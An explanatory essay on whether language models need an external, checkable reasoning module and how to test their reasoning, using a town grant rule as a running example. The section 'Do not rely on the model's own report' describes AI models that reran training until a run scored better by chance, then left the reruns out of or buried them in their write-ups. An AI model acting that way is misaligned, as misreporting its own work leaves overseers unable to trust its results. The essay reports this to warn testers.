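# Whether language models need a separate, verified reasoning module, and how to stress-test one

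## What a separate reasoning module would be and why some want one

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its answer to a question is usually fluent and often right, but nothing in its design guarantees that the answer follows from the facts in the question. Some researchers want to address this by adding a reasoning module, a separate component that draws conclusions in explicit steps that something other than the model can check. Others think language models already learn to reason well enough in training, or soon will. The dispute is partly about evidence and partly about what the word "reasoning" should cover, and the two are easy to confuse without some idea of how these systems work.

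### How a language model arrives at an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text as tokens (words or parts of words). The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then updates these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information between positions in the text, and another operation transforms each vector separately. The network uses the last token's final vector to compute a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this thousands of times for a long answer.

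Training sets the numbers inside the network, called parameters. In pre-training, developers feed the network a vast amount of text, compare its prediction with the token that actually came next, and adjust the parameters to shrink the error. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) point out in *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* that this objective rewards plausible text, whether or not it is correct. For example, a textbook may print a wrong answer to illustrate a common mistake, and a pre-trained model that continues the question with that answer has met its objective. Post-training shifts the target towards correctness. Developers train the model on instructions paired with successful responses, then on human preferences between responses. For the "reasoning models" that began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, they can also use problems whose answers a program can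 check.

Nobody writes rules of inference into the network at any of these stages. Any reasoning the model does is emergent reasoning, an ability it acquires in training without anyone designing a part for it. Chan and colleagues contrast this with the Logic Theorist of 1956 and the General Problem Solver of 1959, early AI programs whose builders set out to simulate human reasoning with rules of formal logic.

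Chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer, helps because it lets the model do more computation and use intermediate results, which stay in the text. A model that must answer at once does the same amount of computation for a hard question as for an easy one. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, cite a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that transformers with chain of thought can solve a strictly larger class of problems than transformers without it. The steps are still predicted tokens, however, and no rule ensures that each step follows logically from the one before.

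### What a solver or a proof checker does

Suppose a town gives out a grant under this rule: an applicant qualifies if resident for two years and either employed or over 65, unless already receiving the grant. Let Q stand for "qualifies", R for "resident for two years", E for "employed", O for "over 65" and G for "already receiving the grant". The rule then becomes

Q ↔ R ∧ (E ∨ O) ∧ ¬G

where ↔ means "exactly when", ∧ "and", ∨ "or" and ¬ "not". Even this short line contains a decision. The English has "if", which strictly gives a way of qualifying and excludes nobody; with a one-way arrow in place of ↔, no one could ever derive that an applicant does not qualify. The formula treats the rule as a complete definition, which is presumably what the town meant.

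Now take Ana, who is 70 and retired, has lived in the town for three years and does not receive the grant. Her conclusion takes four steps:

1. O holds, so E ∨ O holds.
2. R holds, and so does ¬G.
3. Together these give R ∧ (E ∨ O) ∧ ¬G.
4. By the rule, Q: Ana qualifies.

A solver is a program that instead checks, by fixed rules, whether a set of formal statements can all be true together. To test whether Q follows in Ana's case, we give it the rule, the facts about her and the negation of the conclusion, ¬Q. These cannot all be true together, so Q follows. If the file omits whether Ana already receives the grant, the solver finds that either Q or ¬Q could be true, and the right verdict is that the facts do not settle the matter.

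A proof checker takes a finished proof, like the four steps above, and accepts it only if every step follows the rules. It doesn't search for proofs. Lean is the best-known system that contains a proof checker. In the Hilbert calculus, a minimal proof system for logic, each line of a proof must be a premise, match one of three templates, or follow from two earlier lines by a single rule (from "if p then q" and p, conclude q). A checker can verify such a proof just by comparing strings, even though finding the proof can be very hard.

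This difference makes certificates useful. A certificate is evidence, issued with a verdict, that lets a simpler program confirm the verdict. It could be a proof for "Ana qualifies" or, for "this does not follow", an assignment of true and false under which all the facts hold and the conclusion fails. If the simpler program is correct, one can trust a verdict it confirms even when the program that found the verdict is large and full of bugs. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) relies on this in ProofGrid, a benchmark that makes models write and repair machine-checkable proofs. A checker for its proof language needs only a few pages of code, which a person can audit, and it behaves the same way on every run. A language model used as a judge has billions of parameters, and its behaviour may change with the prompt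 or the version. If one language model certifies another, the judge itself still needs to be certified.

A solver or checker is sound if it never accepts a conclusion that doesn't follow from the formal statement. Soundness doesn't ensure that the formal statement matches the intended rule. If someone misplaces the brackets and writes the grant rule as Q ↔ ((R ∧ E) ∨ O) ∧ ¬G, a 70-year-old who moved to the town last month wrongly qualifies. A sound solver will still derive that result, and a sound checker will accept the proof.

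### Three claims inside one proposal

People who ask for a reasoning module usually want the reasoning to be explicit, want something other than the model to check it, and want the rest of the system to act in line with its conclusions. A system can have any one of these properties without the others.

Ordinary chain of thought only makes the steps explicit. A model could write out the steps in Ana's case, but nothing outside the model would check them, and nothing would make the conclusion agree with them.

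A system can check an answer without any visible reasoning. For example, if a model is asked to colour a map so that no two neighbouring regions match, and gives only the colouring, a short program can confirm that it is correct. If the system only logs the result of the check and shows the user the colouring regardless, checking is the only one of the three properties it has.

It is just as easy to build a system that follows a module's conclusions exactly, even though the module shows no steps and nobody has verified it. *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) describes a design in which a small neural network, the router, sends each question to one of several expert modules, and the chosen module's output can serve directly as the system's output. Some of those modules are calculators or databases, but others are neural networks. When a neural module's output is used this way,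 the system adopts a conclusion that has no readable steps behind it and that nobody has checked.

So a vendor who says a product "has a symbolic reasoning component" hasn't told the buyer most of what they need to know. For the grant office, the third property is probably the easiest to overlook, but without it the system could prove that Ana qualifies and still send her a rejection letter.

### The path from question to answer

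In a system with a module in the middle, a question passes through these stages:

question → translation → verdict → reporting step → answer

Translation turns the ordinary-language question into the formal statement the module works on. For Ana, this means producing the formula and deciding that "retired" means ¬E and "three years" means R. The solver or proof checker then returns a verdict, the formal conclusion Q, and the reporting step turns Q into a sentence for Ana. A language model usually does both the translation and the reporting, so only the middle step has a guarantee. A designer can remove the model from the reporting step by enforcement, which means computing the final answer directly from the verdict, for example by printing letter A if the verdict is Q. The drawback is that letter A cannot adapt to what Ana actually asked.

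Karpas and colleagues at AI21 Labs ran into the translation problem early. Their system left arithmetic to a calculator, so every wrong answer came from giving the calculator the wrong numbers or operation. After training only on single-digit sums, the system added nine-digit numbers without error, while GPT-3, a leading model of the time, scored 25.5 percent on four-digit sums and 9.3 percent on five-digit ones. But when the researchers trained the system on numbers written in digits and tested it on numbers spelled out in words, accuracy fell to 15.6 percent. Training on words and testing on digits gave 98.7 percent. The calculator eliminated arithmetic errors, but the researchers had to train the system further to remove translation errors. They concluded that using a module takes extra work, though often an acceptable amount.

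### Where the proposal comes from

The most direct early version of a separate reasoning module for language models seems to come from Nye, Tessler and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Coherence and Consistency in Neural Sequence Models with Dual-System, Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*. They borrow psychology's distinction between a fast, associative "System 1" and a slow, deliberate "System 2". They credit two 2020 papers, one by Goyal and Bengio and one by Garcez and Lamb, with arguing earlier that AI systems would benefit from System 2 reasoning.

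In their system, GPT-3 proposes the next sentence of a story, say "Mary dropped the apple there". A second call to GPT-3 translates the sentence into drop(Mary, apple). A small hand-written program that tracks who holds what finds that Daniel has the apple, rejects the sentence and prompts GPT-3 for another. This design has all three properties, but only for the handful of facts the program tracks. On 200 questions about simple synthetic stories, GPT-3 alone answered 29 percent correctly. Using a neural network to score GPT-3's candidate answers for consistency raised this to 32.5 percent. When GPT-3 only translated and the program did the inference, accuracy was 100 percent. GPT-3 is long obsolete and the stories were very simple, so the 29 percent is weak evidence about today's models. The comparison between the two additions is more interesting, because the neural scorer raised accuracy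 by only 3.5 points.

A year later, Karpas and colleagues wrote that some reasoning "requires a dedicated reasoning process", but they declined to say which computations need one.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has instead argued for separating a system's knowledge of how the world works from the inference procedure that draws answers from it. Both parts can be neural networks, so separating them does not by itself add outside checking. It would let engineers examine or correct the knowledge without retraining the inference procedure.

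### The case for a separate module

One argument for a separate module draws on evidence from the human brain. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes formal linguistic competence (getting the language right) from functional competence (using language to do things, which includes reasoning). Brain imaging shows a network of areas that responds when people read or hear sentences but not when they do arithmetic, follow a logical argument or read computer code. Logic and mathematics engage a different set of areas, even when the problem is stated in words. People with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all language, can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems. Because language and reasoning are separable in the human brain, the one system known to have both, Mahowald and colleagues suggest that models which use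 language as people do will probably need separate machinery for each.

The argument from neuroscience is a fairly weak reason to expect separation, because engineering need not copy anatomy. Mahowald and colleagues acknowledge that a non-modular system could in theory behave the same way, and that the separation might arise in training, which they call emergent modularity, instead of being built in. Human reasoning areas also have no proof checker. A network that developed its own reasoning region would fully satisfy the argument from neuroscience, but the grant office would still have nothing to audit.

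Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argue for outside verification because it can guarantee correctness. In their design, the language model proposes a plan, a bank of outside critics tests it, and the model uses their criticisms to try again. If the critics are sound, any plan that passes them all is correct in the respects they test, even if the model is unreliable. But the critics cannot supply a good plan that the model never proposes. Kambhampati and colleagues object to using the model only to translate problems for a solver, as in the path above. They regard language models as rich if unreliable sources of ideas and background knowledge, and argue that a translation-only design wastes this and inherits the solver's limits on what it can express and how long it can search.

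The reason Kambhampati and colleagues give for why the model needs critics holds up less well now. They argue that a system that spends constant time on each token cannot be doing principled reasoning, because some logical questions take far longer than others. This is true of a model that must answer immediately. They dismiss chain of thought in a footnote as a change to the original prompt, but reasoning models now routinely write out intermediate steps, and the number of steps can grow with the problem. Their point about guarantees still holds, because more steps do not make any step certain to be correct.

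*Forethought* (2026), a system for models that call outside software tools, shows the limits of formal guarantees. Its developers object that reasoning held in a model's weights cannot be checked step by step, so they replace it with an explicit program whose intermediate outputs must each meet a stated contract. But no one can fully formalise whether a chosen tool covers what the user intended, so for that judgment *Forethought* relies on learned components that its developers have validated by experiment. Most real applications probably combine a part that developers can prove correct with a part they can only test.

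### The case that trained reasoning is enough

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, thinks the word "reasoning" misdescribes what transformers compute. A language model is a function κ that maps a context x to a probability distribution over next tokens. Højer argues that if it reasoned logically, it should have two properties. First, rewording x without changing its logic should leave the distribution nearly the same, within some small ε. Second, whenever y follows from x by a valid rule, κ should give y a probability of at least 1 − δ, with δ small. In the grant rule, swapping "employed" and "over 65" should not change the answer, and the model should output that Ana qualifies almost every time. Training on text encourages both properties where the data show them, but it doesn't enforce either. *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, in Communications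 of the ACM, reports that switching the order of items in a query can alone change the answer.

This supports using a module when the goal is a guarantee, because a correct solver, given the grant formula, has ε and δ at zero by construction. As an argument about what reasoning is, however, it applies equally to the solver. Højer formally describes a process that moves between finitely many states, and that description also fits any ordinary computer running a solver in limited memory.

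Unlike Højer, Kempt and Lavie define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information, which can be purely behavioural. By their definition, a model reasons when it imitates thinking aloud, tries a path, detects an error and tries another, whether or not it understands anything. They concede that the result is brittle and that one wrong step can carry through to the conclusion. They therefore agree with Højer that the model's output is not guaranteed to be correct, which matters more than the name to someone deciding whether to buy or build a module.

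Konstantine Arkoudas's *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023) called the model "utterly incapable of reasoning". Three years later, Arkoudas and Batzoglou considered it settled that language models can reason, and reported that proof-writing tasks that had looked too hard in late 2024 were easy for the best models within a year. But they still deny that this ability is modular. In conventional software, a function runs in isolation, so a routine that works alone also works inside a large program. In a transformer, everything else in the context can affect each small inference through attention, and models often write a faulty step in a long proof but reject the same step when they see it alone. The claim that reasoning isn't modular is inferred from the models' behaviour, and it concerns models up to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer ones have since replaced.

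Arkoudas and Batzoglou also offer an explanation for the rapid progress. Many strong models now come with search, reranking and guidance from verifiers, and developers often train the network on the results. If the gains come from this, "emergent" reasoning succeeds partly because of outside checking done during training instead of at the time of use. The grant office would then benefit from the checker on average, but it would have no certificate for Ana's case.

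## Testing the model's own reasoning first

It makes sense to write down what the task requires and test the model against that before choosing a reasoning module. If the model alone is good enough, a module only adds cost and a translation step that can go wrong. A grant office that decides 10,000 applications a year might accept a model that gets 99.5 percent of them right, provided that applicants can appeal and a clerk can correct the 50 mistakes. An office that has to defend its reasons for every rejection in court probably could not accept that model.

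Researchers mostly test a model's reasoning in three ways. They score its final answers, have it write proofs that a program can check, or reword a question without changing its logic and see whether the answer changes. Roughly, the first measures how often the model is right, the second whether it has valid reasons for its answers, and the third whether it answers equivalent questions consistently. A model can do well on one test and badly on another.

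### Scoring final answers

The grant office can take a few hundred old files that experienced clerks have decided, remove the decisions, and count how often the model agrees with the clerks. A later section covers how many files are enough. If the office needs only a low error rate on files of this sort, it needs no further test. But the model may reach the right answers by a method that fails on other files.

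In early work on small transformers, *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020), the researchers generated short sets of facts ("Bob is big") and rules ("Big people are rough") in plain English. They used a formal reasoner to work out which further statements followed, then trained a transformer to label statements true or false. Accuracy reached 99 percent. A network trained on chains of up to three inferences scored 97.6 percent on chains of five, which looks like a general ability to chain rules, but one trained on chains of up to two scored only 37.2 percent on chains of five. The researchers left open whether the networks were reasoning.

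*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022) gave a reason for doubt. BERT, a similar network, scored well on problems generated in the same way as its training data, but it had not learned the correct reasoning function and failed on other problems of the same type. The paper's explanation is that even simple statistics of a logic problem reveal a lot about the answer. For example, the more rules a problem contains, the more statements tend to follow from it, so a network can do better than chance by counting rules. Such clues are inherent to logic problems, and there are too many to remove from the data.

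In *A Study of Modus Ponens in Transformer Models*, Pirozelli and Cozman (2025) reduced the task to a single rule: from p and "p implies q", conclude q. They trained small networks from scratch on problems written in meaningless letters. The networks scored above 99 percent on two-step problems. They also learned the three-step training examples almost perfectly, but never generalised to new three-step problems. Pirozelli and Cozman propose that the networks memorise which rules link up, which requires about 420,000 combinations for two steps, by the most economical count, and about 274 million for three.

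These networks were tiny by current standards and had to answer at once, with no chain of thought, so the results are little evidence of how well a 2026 reasoning model reasons. They are more relevant to testing. High accuracy on a test that resembles the training data doesn't show whether a model learned a rule or a shortcut. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, cite an odd case in which GPT-3.5 scored higher on two logic benchmarks when prompted to avoid logical reasoning. The grant office's old files could also hide a shortcut. If nearly every applicant over 65 in the files qualified, a model that looked only at age would do well. The office should therefore add cases that are rare in the files, such as a 70-year-old who already receives the grant.

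### Scoring proofs

A proof shows whether the model had valid grounds, and a program can check it. Arkoudas and Batzoglou built ProofGrid to test models this way, and ran 24 models on its 15 tasks. Twelve tasks use the same kind of logic as the grant formula, and three use equations. Depending on the task, a model has to write a proof, find the first error in one, restore hidden parts, or fill a gap of several steps. The symbols have no meaning outside the problem, so a model cannot rely on knowing that, say, pensioners usually qualify.

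An ordinary proof checker would reject a good argument because of a missing semicolon. The ProofGrid checker repairs small errors of form and reports the first substantive error, which separates mistakes in reasoning from mistakes in formatting. When models wrote proofs in the Hilbert calculus, the minimal system described earlier, these repairs raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 55 to 71 percent and GPT-5.2's from 26 to 39 percent. The lower figures are the relevant ones for anyone who plans to send a model's proofs to an ordinary checker without building in the same repairs.

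Scores fall steeply from the easier tasks to the harder ones (all figures are percentages):

| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check 300 proofs | 96 | 84 | 93 | 1 |
| The same, counting only the 53 faulty proofs | 88 | 64 | 75 | 2 |
| Fill gaps in proofs with equations | 82 | 61 | 41 | 1 |
| Write short Hilbert proofs (with repairs) | 71 | 39 | 14 | 1 |
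| Write longer Hilbert proofs | 12 | 6 | 0 | – |

The first two rows show why the mix of test cases matters. Only 53 of the 300 proofs contained an error, so a program that approved everything would score 82 percent. GPT-5.2 scored two points higher overall and located the error in only 64 percent of the faulty proofs. An office that mainly fears wrongful approvals should separately report accuracy on the cases that ought to fail.

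Models that score similarly on final-answer tests can also differ widely on proof tasks. On MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems with short answers, GPT-4.1 scored 87.6 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91 percent. On ProofGrid's basic proof-writing task, they scored 35 and 94 percent, respectively.

Some of the hardest problems contain a contradiction that appears only when all the conditions are combined. For example, suppose that each road between towns is either open or closed, and each town is required to have either an odd or an even number of open roads. Adding up the open roads town by town counts each one twice, so the total must be even. If an odd number of towns must have an odd count, the requirements cannot all be met, even though no single one looks wrong. Models do badly on such problems, but so do many standard solvers, whose basic method provably needs extremely long proofs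 for some of them. A model's failure on these problems therefore doesn't justify attaching just any solver.

The failures can also look authoritative. On one problem that did have a proof, GPT-5.2 wrote that no proof could exist and gave an assignment of true and false values as a counterexample. A few lines of code could have shown that the counterexample was wrong, but a person reading the answer might well have believed it.

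If a model knew when it was likely to be wrong, a designer could call an expensive module only in those cases. Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested this on the task of filling gaps in equational proofs. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and they read the five levels as probabilities of 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95 percent. The expected calibration error is the average distance between stated confidence and actual accuracy:

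ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers at confidence level k and n is the total, 200. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had an error of 0.12, and Claude Opus 4.5 had 0.13. Every other model's error was above 0.2, including that of Gemini 3 Pro, which had the second-best accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 wrongly declared more than 150 gaps impossible to fill, with a median confidence of 4 out of 5. At the top confidence level, GPT-5.2 was off by less than one point and Opus 4.5 by five. A rule such as "call the module unless confidence is 5" might therefore work for those two models on this task. For any other model or task, the designer would have to measure the error first.

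### Proof steps that a model rejects when it sees them alone

In one ProofGrid proof, GPT-5.2 derived A15 from "A16 or A15". That is like concluding that an applicant is over 65 after knowing only that the applicant is employed or over 65. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 about this inference in isolation, the model rejected it and gave the obvious counterexample.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou checked how general this was. Nine leading models had each tried to write proofs for 300 problems. The researchers took one faulty step from every proof with a logical error and asked the model that wrote it whether the step's conclusion followed. All nine models rejected every step, and on average rated the question between trivial and easy.

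To measure this, they define an Epistemic Stability Index (ESI). Let D₂ be the model's 300 proofs and D₁ its separate judgements about single steps. Inc is the set of proofs in D₂ that conflict with some judgement in D₁, and f = |Inc| / |D₂| is their share. The index is

ESI = 1 − log(1 + γf) / log(1 + γ), with γ = 5.

A model with no conflicts scores 1, and a model whose proofs all conflict with its own judgements scores 0. The logarithm makes the first few conflicts lower the score more than later ones. For GPT-5.2, 58 proofs conflicted, so f = 58/300 ≈ 0.19 and ESI = 1 − log(1.97)/log(6) ≈ 0.62.

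| Model | Proofs in conflict (of 300) | Share | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 54% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | 160 | 53% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.1 | 122 | 41% | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 114 | 38% | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91 | 30% | 0.48 |
| Grok 4 | 82 | 27% | 0.52 |
| o3 | 79 | 26% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61 | 20% | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 58 | 19% | 0.62 |

Arkoudas and Batzoglou read the index as a probability, and write that a random GPT-5.2 proof has a nearly 40 percent chance of conflicting with the model's own judgements. This is a mistake because the index uses a logarithmic scale. The actual chance is the plain share of proofs that conflict, 19 percent. They also write that for more than half of these models a proof is more likely than not to conflict, but this is true only of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. The plain share is the better number to quote, though it can be too low for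 a model that gives up and returns empty proofs, as o3 often did. An empty proof has no steps to reject, so it counts as stable.

The finding itself seems solid: models make errors in long proofs that they can recognise elsewhere. The inference that they therefore lack a modular reasoning ability is weaker. It rests on a comparison that changes two things at once, because the model first writes a step inside a long proof and then judges the step alone. The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro show what is missing:

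| | Alone | Inside a long proof |
|---|---|---|
| Judging steps | rejects all 61 faulty steps | judges 96% of proofs correctly |
| Writing steps | no comparable figure | logical errors in 61 of 300 proofs |

If interference from the surrounding text were the main cause, models should also be bad at judging steps inside a long proof, and get worse as the proof grows. For the top 12 models, length made little difference on proofs of up to about 150 steps. GPT-5.2 did wrongly fault 12 percent of the correct proofs in this task, which is some evidence for interference. But for the best model, at least, writing seems harder than judging in the same kind of context.

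The data would also look the same if the model had a separate, reliable ability to judge steps but did not use it on every line it wrote. A conventional program would fail in the same way if its proof-writing routine never called its perfect checking function. Some errors may instead come from mixing up premise numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro once cited premise 16 where premise 15 would have made the step valid. When the step is shown alone, it contains the formula itself instead of a number, so this mix-up cannot happen. Arkoudas and Batzoglou consider this explanation and give other errors that it does not fit. Deciding between these explanations would take an experiment that fills the empty cell of the table, or evidence from inside the network, which the next section covers.

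A builder can use the finding without settling the question. If a model reliably rejects its own bad steps when it sees them alone, a simple first measure is to send each step back to it in a fresh context. Before relying on this, the builder would need to know how often the model also rejects good steps. The researchers didn't measure that, because they showed the models only faulty steps.

### Rewording the question

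The grant rule gives a simple example of a reworded test item. Here is the rule, written as a full definition:

*An applicant qualifies exactly when they have lived in the town for two years, are employed or over 65, and do not already receive the grant.*

And here it is in negative form:

*An applicant fails to qualify exactly when at least one of these is true: they have lived in the town for less than two years; they are neither employed nor over 65; they already receive the grant.*

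In symbols, Q ↔ R ∧ (E ∨ O) ∧ ¬G has become ¬Q ↔ ¬R ∨ (¬E ∧ ¬O) ∨ G. A solver can confirm the two formulas are equivalent by showing that no assignment makes one true and the other false. We then give the model each version with Ana's details (70, retired, three years in the town, no grant so far) and ask whether she qualifies.

If the model answers "yes" to one version and "no" to the other, one of the answers must be wrong, even if we don't know which. A program can therefore generate thousands of such pairs without a person having to decide the correct answer to each.

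However, a changed answer does not show where the model went wrong. Jiang and Zhai borrow a distinction from cognitive science between reasoning *to* an interpretation (working out what the problem says) and reasoning *from* it (drawing the conclusion). The model may have read "neither employed nor over 65" as "not employed, or not over 65". Ana is retired, so on that reading she fails. A solver would not help here, because a model that misreads the rule will probably also mistranslate it. Giving the model the two formulas in symbols is one way to check for a misreading. If its answers now agree, the trouble probably lies in reading the English, and the office needs better translation more than a solver.

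The tester can also cause the answer to change by accident, for example by keeping the town's original "if" in one version and writing "exactly when" in the other. Ben, who is 40, unemployed and a resident of five years, does not qualify under "exactly when", but "if", read strictly, leaves his case open, so a careful model should give two different answers.

Pairs where the answer should change are equally important, for instance a pair where Ana moved to the town last month in one version. Without them, a model that approves everyone gets a perfect score for consistency.

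### What rewording tests have found

Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing, and use it to check a relation between two outputs when they don't know the right output for either. In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) apply it to logic problems that come with both an English text and a formula. They change the formula by one of 20 rules that preserve its logic, then have a language model turn the result back into English. This avoids a common fault of paraphrase tests, in which swapping "car" for "vehicle" unintentionally changes which conclusions follow. They generated 76,298 pairs from three existing benchmarks and tested six models on 3,091 of them, asking whether each conclusion was true, false or unknown given the premises.

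Between 20.8 percent (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) and 29.4 percent (DeepSeek Reasoner) of the pairs got two different answers. The rate depended on what had changed. The examples here adapt the rules to Ana's case:

| What changes | Example | Pairs with different answers (average of six models) |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion | "Ana qualifies, or five times five equals one" | 33.8% |
| The names | "employed" becomes "has property P" throughout | 33.1% |
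| The logical form of a statement | "if employed, then eligible" becomes "not employed, or eligible" | 24.8% |
| The set of premises | the same facts in another order, or one fact twice | 16.3% |

The effect of changing names is the most telling because it suggests that the models were using the words' meanings as well as the logical connections between statements. The next section discusses a related problem, the confusion of validity with plausibility. The figure for changed conclusions may be somewhat too high. When the original conclusion is false, adding "or five times five equals one" leaves it false only if the reader uses arithmetic. A very literal model that used only the premises could defensibly answer "unknown".

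GPT-5.2 answered 73.3 percent of the original questions correctly, but it got both versions right in only 56.8 percent of pairs. Its two answers differed in another 26.8 percent, and in the remaining 16.4 percent it gave the same wrong answer twice, which a consistency test alone would not detect. Asking for step-by-step reasoning without examples raised the rate of differing answers from 23.1 to 26.8 percent, while prompts with worked examples cut it to 18.6 percent.

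Zhou and colleagues audited 360 of the reported inconsistencies and found only five caused by the test itself, four from a bad rewording and one from misreading the model's output. The count of bad rewordings may be too low, because GPT-5.4 screened the cases first and people checked only the 54 it flagged. A tester should also send some items twice without any change, because a model's answers can vary from run to run even when the wording stays the same.

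Other 2026 studies find the same weakness. *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026) reports that 21.1 to 37.5 percent of answers changed under equivalent rewording, and that adding the equivalence rules to the prompt was not enough to fix this.

Raising a model's reasoning effort, a setting that lets it write a longer chain of thought before it answers, can help a great deal. Jiang and Zhai gave models a shuffled list of comparisons ("Amy is in front of Bob") and asked about the two people at the ends of the line. They then rewrote the list using the opposite relation ("Bob is behind Amy"). With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 gave matching answers to 79.2 percent of pairs. At high effort it reached 99.4 percent, on lines of up to 1,024 people. At 2,048 people, accuracy was 94 percent on the original wording but 65 percent on the rewritten one. The researchers also presented the longest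 lists differently, so length may not be the only cause of the drop.

Their scoring method is worth copying. For yes-or-no questions, let R be the share of pairs with both answers right, D the share with both wrong, and U the share with exactly one right. Then accuracy is R + U/2 and consistency is R + D. Reporting R, D and U keeps high consistency from hiding low accuracy. On the longest lists, for example, GPT-5.4 at low effort had a consistency of 82.5 percent, but its accuracy was 64.5 percent on one wording and 53 percent on the other, not far from guessing.

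More reasoning effort does not always make a model more consistent. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 questions and four reformulations of each. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 answered 98.9 percent of the original questions correctly, but got all five versions right for only 86.6 percent of them. Chance explains part of that gap, since five independent answers at 98.9 percent accuracy would all be right about 95 percent of the time. At high effort the total was still 86.6 percent, but results changed by question type. The share of questions with all five versions right rose from 50 to 94 percent on stacked negations ("it is not the case that it is not true that…"). It fell from 92 to 20 percent on questions about "all" and "some", because the model kept answering "cannot be determined". Gu and Chen count all 119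 of these answers as errors. They checked the correct answers by hand, but "all" and "some" are easy to get wrong, so it would be sensible to run those 50 questions through a solver before drawing conclusions from so large a drop. The older o4-mini, which was trained specifically for reasoning, got all five versions right for 96.9 percent of questions.

### Do not rely on the model's own report

A study from the research group Epoch AI suggests that it is unsafe to rely on a model's own account of how it reached its result and whether the result holds up, though doing so would save a lot of work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave 3,000 hours of processor time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new training method for language models. They compared the results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15 percent of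 that method's gain once they adjusted for training time, and Fable 5 achieved no real gain.

Both models nevertheless reported improvements. They had repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their logs show that they recognised this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out. Both write-ups also described the new mechanisms at length without making clear that they did little or already existed. Owen and Bye note that the statements were not directly untrue and leave open how deliberate this was.

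This was open-ended research with strong pressure to show a gain, so the behaviour may be rarer in routine decisions about grants. Even so, a tester should score what the model did, using the logs and an outside check, and should test the model's summary like any other output. This also matters for systems with a separate reasoning module, because the same kind of model usually writes the final report to the user.

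### Testing the model that will actually be used

Most of these scores come from models that developers have since replaced. The newest models in ProofGrid are GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the newest in *LGMT* are GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Neither Jiang and Zhai nor Gu and Chen tested a model newer than GPT-5.4. The Epoch AI study includes GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, but it measures research ability and doesn't test consistency under rewording. Newer systems have proved open problems in mathematics, so they would probably score much higher on proofs than the models in the tables above. It is harder to guess whether they would also give the same answer to a reworded question, because the two abilities did not always improve together in these tests.

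The grant office therefore has to run the tests itself, on the exact model, prompt and effort setting it would use, and rerun them when any of these changes. It can reuse the methods even where the published numbers are out of date. A reasonable order is to start with files it has already decided, including the rare combinations, then reword each file several ways and record R, D and U. If the model falls short, the office should repeat the failed items in symbols to see whether the model misread the text or reasoned wrongly. Proof tests are worth the extra effort only if the office has to show the grounds for its decisions. If it must show them for every applicant, even a very good score will not be enough, because a score measures only average performance.

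## Looking inside the network for a reasoning component

Behavioural tests can't show whether training has already built something like a reasoning module inside the network. Mahowald and colleagues called this possibility emergent modularity. If it has happened, a buyer could reasonably ask why the model needs a second, external module.

A reasoning component would have to hold the intermediate conclusions of an argument, and the later steps would have to depend on what it held. The model should also be able to do much of its other work without the component. Researchers can test all of this on real models, as long as they don't assume that the network uses all the information they can read from it.

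### Readable information and used information

The layers update a vector for each token, which researchers call the residual stream. To find out what it encodes, they often train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the vector as input. The grant office could run a few thousand applications through a model, record the vector for the last token of each, and train a probe to predict whether the applicant is over 65. If the probe is right 99 percent of the time, the vector contains that information.

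The model may still ignore the information when it decides the case. Tracking age can help a network predict the next word in a letter, whether or not the network uses age to apply the grant rule. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares such a signal to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it.

To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers change the vector and let the remaining layers run. They can remove a piece of information. If v is a vector of length 1 pointing in the "over 65" direction, they replace the residual vector h with

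h − (h·v)v

which leaves nothing along v. Or they can swap the information, taking out "over 65" and putting in the same amount of "under 65".

A swap is usually better evidence than a removal. Removing almost anything can damage the network, so a wrong answer may only reflect that damage, and researchers have to compare the result with removing a random direction. With a swap, they can predict one particular new answer. Suppose the swap changes the answer for Ana, who is retired, from "qualifies" to "does not qualify", but changes nothing for a 70-year-old who still has a job. Then the model is using age in the way the rule requires.

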